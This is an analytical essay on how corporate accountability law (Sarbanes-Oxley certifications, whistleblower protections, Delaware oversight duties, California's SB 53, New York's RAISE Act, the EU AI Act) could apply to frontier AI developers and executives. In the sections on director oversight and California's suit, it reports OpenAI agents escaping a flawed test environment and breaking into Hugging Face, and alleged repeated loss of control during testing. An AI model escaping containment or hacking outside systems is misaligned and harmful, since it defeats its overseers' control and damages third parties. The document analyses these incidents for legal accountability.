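Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a statement with every quarterly and annual report. Each certifies that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Both also take responsibility for the company's controls and report their conclusions on whether those controls work.

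They must also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about every significant weakness in the accounting controls, and about any fraud by managers, however small. A finance chief who knows that nobody has checked the sales contracts for months must therefore either tell the committee or sign a false certification.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter statement, backed by criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the executive does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

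Prosecutors have seldom used these penalties. Their first major case concerned HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by roughly $2.7 billion. One former finance chief, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to false certification in 2003. A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, in 2005, even though five former finance chiefs testified against him.

Alison Frankel, in her 2012 Reuters column *Sarbanes-Oxley's lost promise*, partly blamed the way large companies prepare certifications. Division heads sign statements to their superiors, who sign statements to the finance chief, so a chief executive can say that he relied on dozens of signatures. Prosecutors also gain little from Section 906. They must prove that the executive knew the report was false, and if they can do that, they can usually charge him with securities fraud instead.

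The SEC needs less proof for a civil case. In 2014 it accused two executives of QSGI, a small computer equipment company, of signing certifications while hiding weak inventory controls from the auditor. The finance chief settled for $23,000 and a five-year ban on working as a public company accountant or executive.

Few prosecutions could mean that few executives lie or that lies are hard to prove. Investors, at least, seem to have learned little from the certifications. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied a one-off SEC order in 2002 that required the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts by a deadline. The share prices of companies that met the deadline reacted no differently from those of companies that missed it.

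### Complaints and retaliation

Executives can certify only what they know, and employees often know things that executives don't. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, while the SEC exposed 7%.

Section 301 requires the audit committee to set up a channel for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used records from about a thousand US companies and found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Companies where staff trust the hotline may also be better run in other ways, but the result suggests that a low number of reports is a bad sign.

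Complainants' anonymity also needs protection from senior executives. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters about a banker he had helped recruit. British regulators fined him £642,430, and he kept his job.

Section 806 lets employees of listed companies seek reinstatement and back pay if the company retaliates against them for reporting suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules. An employee first complains to the Labor Department, and can take the case to a federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days. A dismissed employee has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

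These terms favour the employee, yet few employees won. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) found that in the first three years of decisions, the department's investigators ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6%) and its judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5%). Many employees lost on legal points, such as missing the deadline, then 90 days, or working for a subsidiary that the law did not clearly cover. Moberly also concluded that investigators had often applied the burden of proof too favourably to employers.

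Later figures were no better. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2008 that the department had ruled for employees in 17 of 1,273 complaints since 2002 and had dismissed 841. These counts leave out settlements, which paid some employees without a ruling, and some of the complaints were probably weak.

Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 2010. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that an employee does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, who brought that case, lost his job in 2012 and won about $900,000 from a jury in 2017. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial because of the jury instructions.

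Paying whistleblowers has attracted more reports than protecting them has. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases, and had paid more than $2 billion by September 2024.

### Reporting a skipped safety test

Section 806 would help few safety researchers. Suppose a tester at a listed developer reports that colleagues skipped a required biology test. She has a claim only if she reasonably believes that the company also misled its investors or broke an SEC rule.

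California's SB 53 covers her more directly. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects California-based employees who assess or manage risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send the person reporting a monthly update on the investigation.

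Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people who qualify for its whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) criticises this change in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. But an older state law protects any California-based employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a colleague with authority to investigate. A developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so the older law would protect an engineer with no safety duties who reported that the developer had skipped a test its framework required.

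Both laws protect employees only when they report to certain people or bodies. SB 53 lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors and colleagues with power to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. The law would therefore not clearly have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October for what they told METR, even if their account is right. A developer could easily extend its own policy to cover reports to evaluators it has hired.

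In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

### When directors fail to ask

Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are incorporated, requires directors to oversee the company. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law.

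A plaintiff can win by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up such a system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In both cases she has to show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

For two decades, judges dismissed nearly all such suits at an early stage. In 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. The directors pointed out that government inspectors visited Blue Bell's plants and that managers reported to the board on operations in general. The court found this insufficient to dismiss the suit because the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring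 managers to report problems.

A lower court applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the court ruled that officers have a similar duty within their own areas. A head of personnel, for example, has to watch for harassment and report serious signs of it to superiors, but isn't responsible for food safety.

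Model safety would probably count as mission critical at Anthropic or OpenAI. Each depends heavily on one kind of product, as Blue Bell does, and has published documents on how that product could contribute to mass deaths. The argument is weaker for Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

Even so, a suit could easily fail. In 2020, hackers used software from SolarWinds to enter the systems of government agencies and companies. A Delaware judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds, but dismissed the case against its directors in 2022. The judge found that the company had not broken a law, and that a committee that reports poorly is still an attempt at oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI also have safety committees, so a plaintiff would struggle to argue that their directors had made no attempt at oversight.

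A plaintiff might do better with evidence of ignored warnings. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Those facts would matter more in a suit against an officer who knew of the concerns than in one against directors who never heard of them. In both cases, the plaintiff would still need to prove bad faith.

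SB 53 may strengthen such claims. Delaware directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if the company would profit. Before SB 53, a director who approved a launch that broke the company's safety framework could call it a business decision. Now the director may be approving a violation of California law, unless management amends the framework first.

These suits also compensate the company rather than the people its models harm, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf. If a model helped someone release a virus but the company itself lost little, the directors might owe little too.

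### What the AI laws punish

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 906 | Knowingly false certification of accounts | $5 million and 20 years in prison | The executive |
| California's SB 53 | Breaking the company's own framework, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or failing to report incidents | $1 million per violation | The company |
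| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar failures | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The company |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act's duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company |

California's fine is small for a frontier developer. SB 53 applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine can be at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

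The total penalty in California also depends on how a court counts violations, as a dispute from September 2026 shows. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for three models released after May. OpenAI says it is "confident" it complies and that the framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A court that found against OpenAI could impose at most $3 million if it counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

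New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. A proposed second version of the Act would also require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

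The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Refusing to sign the Code of Practice does not exempt a developer. Meta, which has not signed, still has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen note that companies in its position may face more requests for information.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

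OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company says it takes such incidents seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's heading lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which are far older than SB 53 and don't depend on a company having written a safety framework. That may be part of their appeal to the state, because SB 53 fits the Hugging Face incident badly. The state had said the break-in fell below the law's threshold for reporting incidents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says the governor should not have vetoed his broader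 bill in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Congress could override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had passed no such law by mid-November, and the president opposes federal legislation. The Senate's version would weaken the link between a developer's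 penalties and its own promises, because a duty of care applies regardless of what the developer has promised.

### If broken promises cost money

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies must follow their rules, but that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that chooses its own rules can reduce its risk of a fine by behaving better or by promising less.

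Suppose a developer's lawyer is choosing between two drafts of a framework. One promises to test every model for biological risks at least 14 days before release, and the other promises to test "at appropriate points". If a test finishes 11 days before release, the company has broken the first promise but probably not the second. A cautious lawyer therefore chooses the second draft, although the first would be more useful to the public.

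American courts have encouraged companies to keep their codes of conduct vague. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had broken the company's code. Shareholders sued because he had publicly praised the code, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, holding that such codes are "inherently aspirational". A code that promised something specific and checkable would have given the shareholders a better case.

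The evidence that SB 53 has already made frameworks vaguer is weak. In February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, so the law may never have covered that promise, and the company gave other reasons for the change. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, before California passed the law. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself by calling its own wording ambiguous (Fortune, 2026), but poor drafting could explain the ambiguity as well as legal caution could.

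The clearest effect so far may be that companies keep their more ambitious promises in voluntary policies, outside the documents that carry fines.

Defenders of these laws reply that a developer has to promise something. SB 53 lists topics every framework must cover, such as risk assessment, outside evaluation and the security of model weights, and the state can fine a company that publishes a document that omits them. OpenAI's case gives this reply some support. Its *Preparedness Framework* has no category for loss of control or harmful manipulation, but its compliance document covers both. Both are among the four risks in the EU's Code, so the legal minimum seems to have made OpenAI promise more than it otherwise would have.

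Requiring companies to address a list of topics does more to prevent omissions than to prevent vague answers. A company can cover outside evaluation, for example, by saying that it consults experts where appropriate. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while letting the government verify their claims, and considers it an open question how much detail California should demand. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a fast-changing technology, but a regulator could still require each promise to have a date, a responsible person and a result that someone can check.

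SB 53 scales fines to the severity of the violation, so California's attorney general could seek a small fine when a company discovers, reports and fixes its own broken promise, and the maximum when it hides one. Companies would then have less reason to avoid making precise promises.

### What an executive could sign

SB 53 does not require any executive to personally certify a model, but it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

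A personal certificate could borrow from Section 302, but nobody could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. Accounts describe a quarter that has ended, whereas a model's safety depends partly on what users will do with it. The table shows how far a chief executive could go:

| Statement | Could he truthfully sign it? | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| This model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon | No | Tests show only the help that testers managed to get |
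| We ran every test our framework requires on the version we released, except those listed | Yes | Test logs and dates |
| The safeguards in our safety report were working for all customers at release, except those listed | Yes, after someone has checked | System records and an auditor's sample |
| I have told the board's safety committee about every serious objection from safety staff | Yes, as far as he knows | Written objections and a statement from the head of safety |
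| I believe the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, as an opinion | His reasons, and the evidence against them |

In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about documents for selling shares, the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an honest opinion if it leaves out facts that would change how a reasonable investor understood the opinion. By the same logic, a chief executive who certified that he considered the risk acceptable would have to mention that his head of safety disagreed.

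The head of safety should sign a separate certificate covering the tests and safeguards she supervises, with any reservations attached. If the certificate went straight to the board's safety committee, the chief executive could not edit it or later claim that she had reassured him. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already decide together on the Risk Report, so signing would add little work.

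Severe penalties for honest mistakes would make good people reluctant to take the job and encourage the rest to sign only statements their lawyers had made meaningless. Criminal liability therefore makes sense only for deliberate lies and concealment. But if a certificate covers only what the executive knows, he has a reason not to ask questions. British banking rules address this by letting regulators punish a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in his area. A developer could partly achieve the same effect by requiring the certificate to list the people the chief executive questioned, the records he saw and the tests that were unfinished when he signed.
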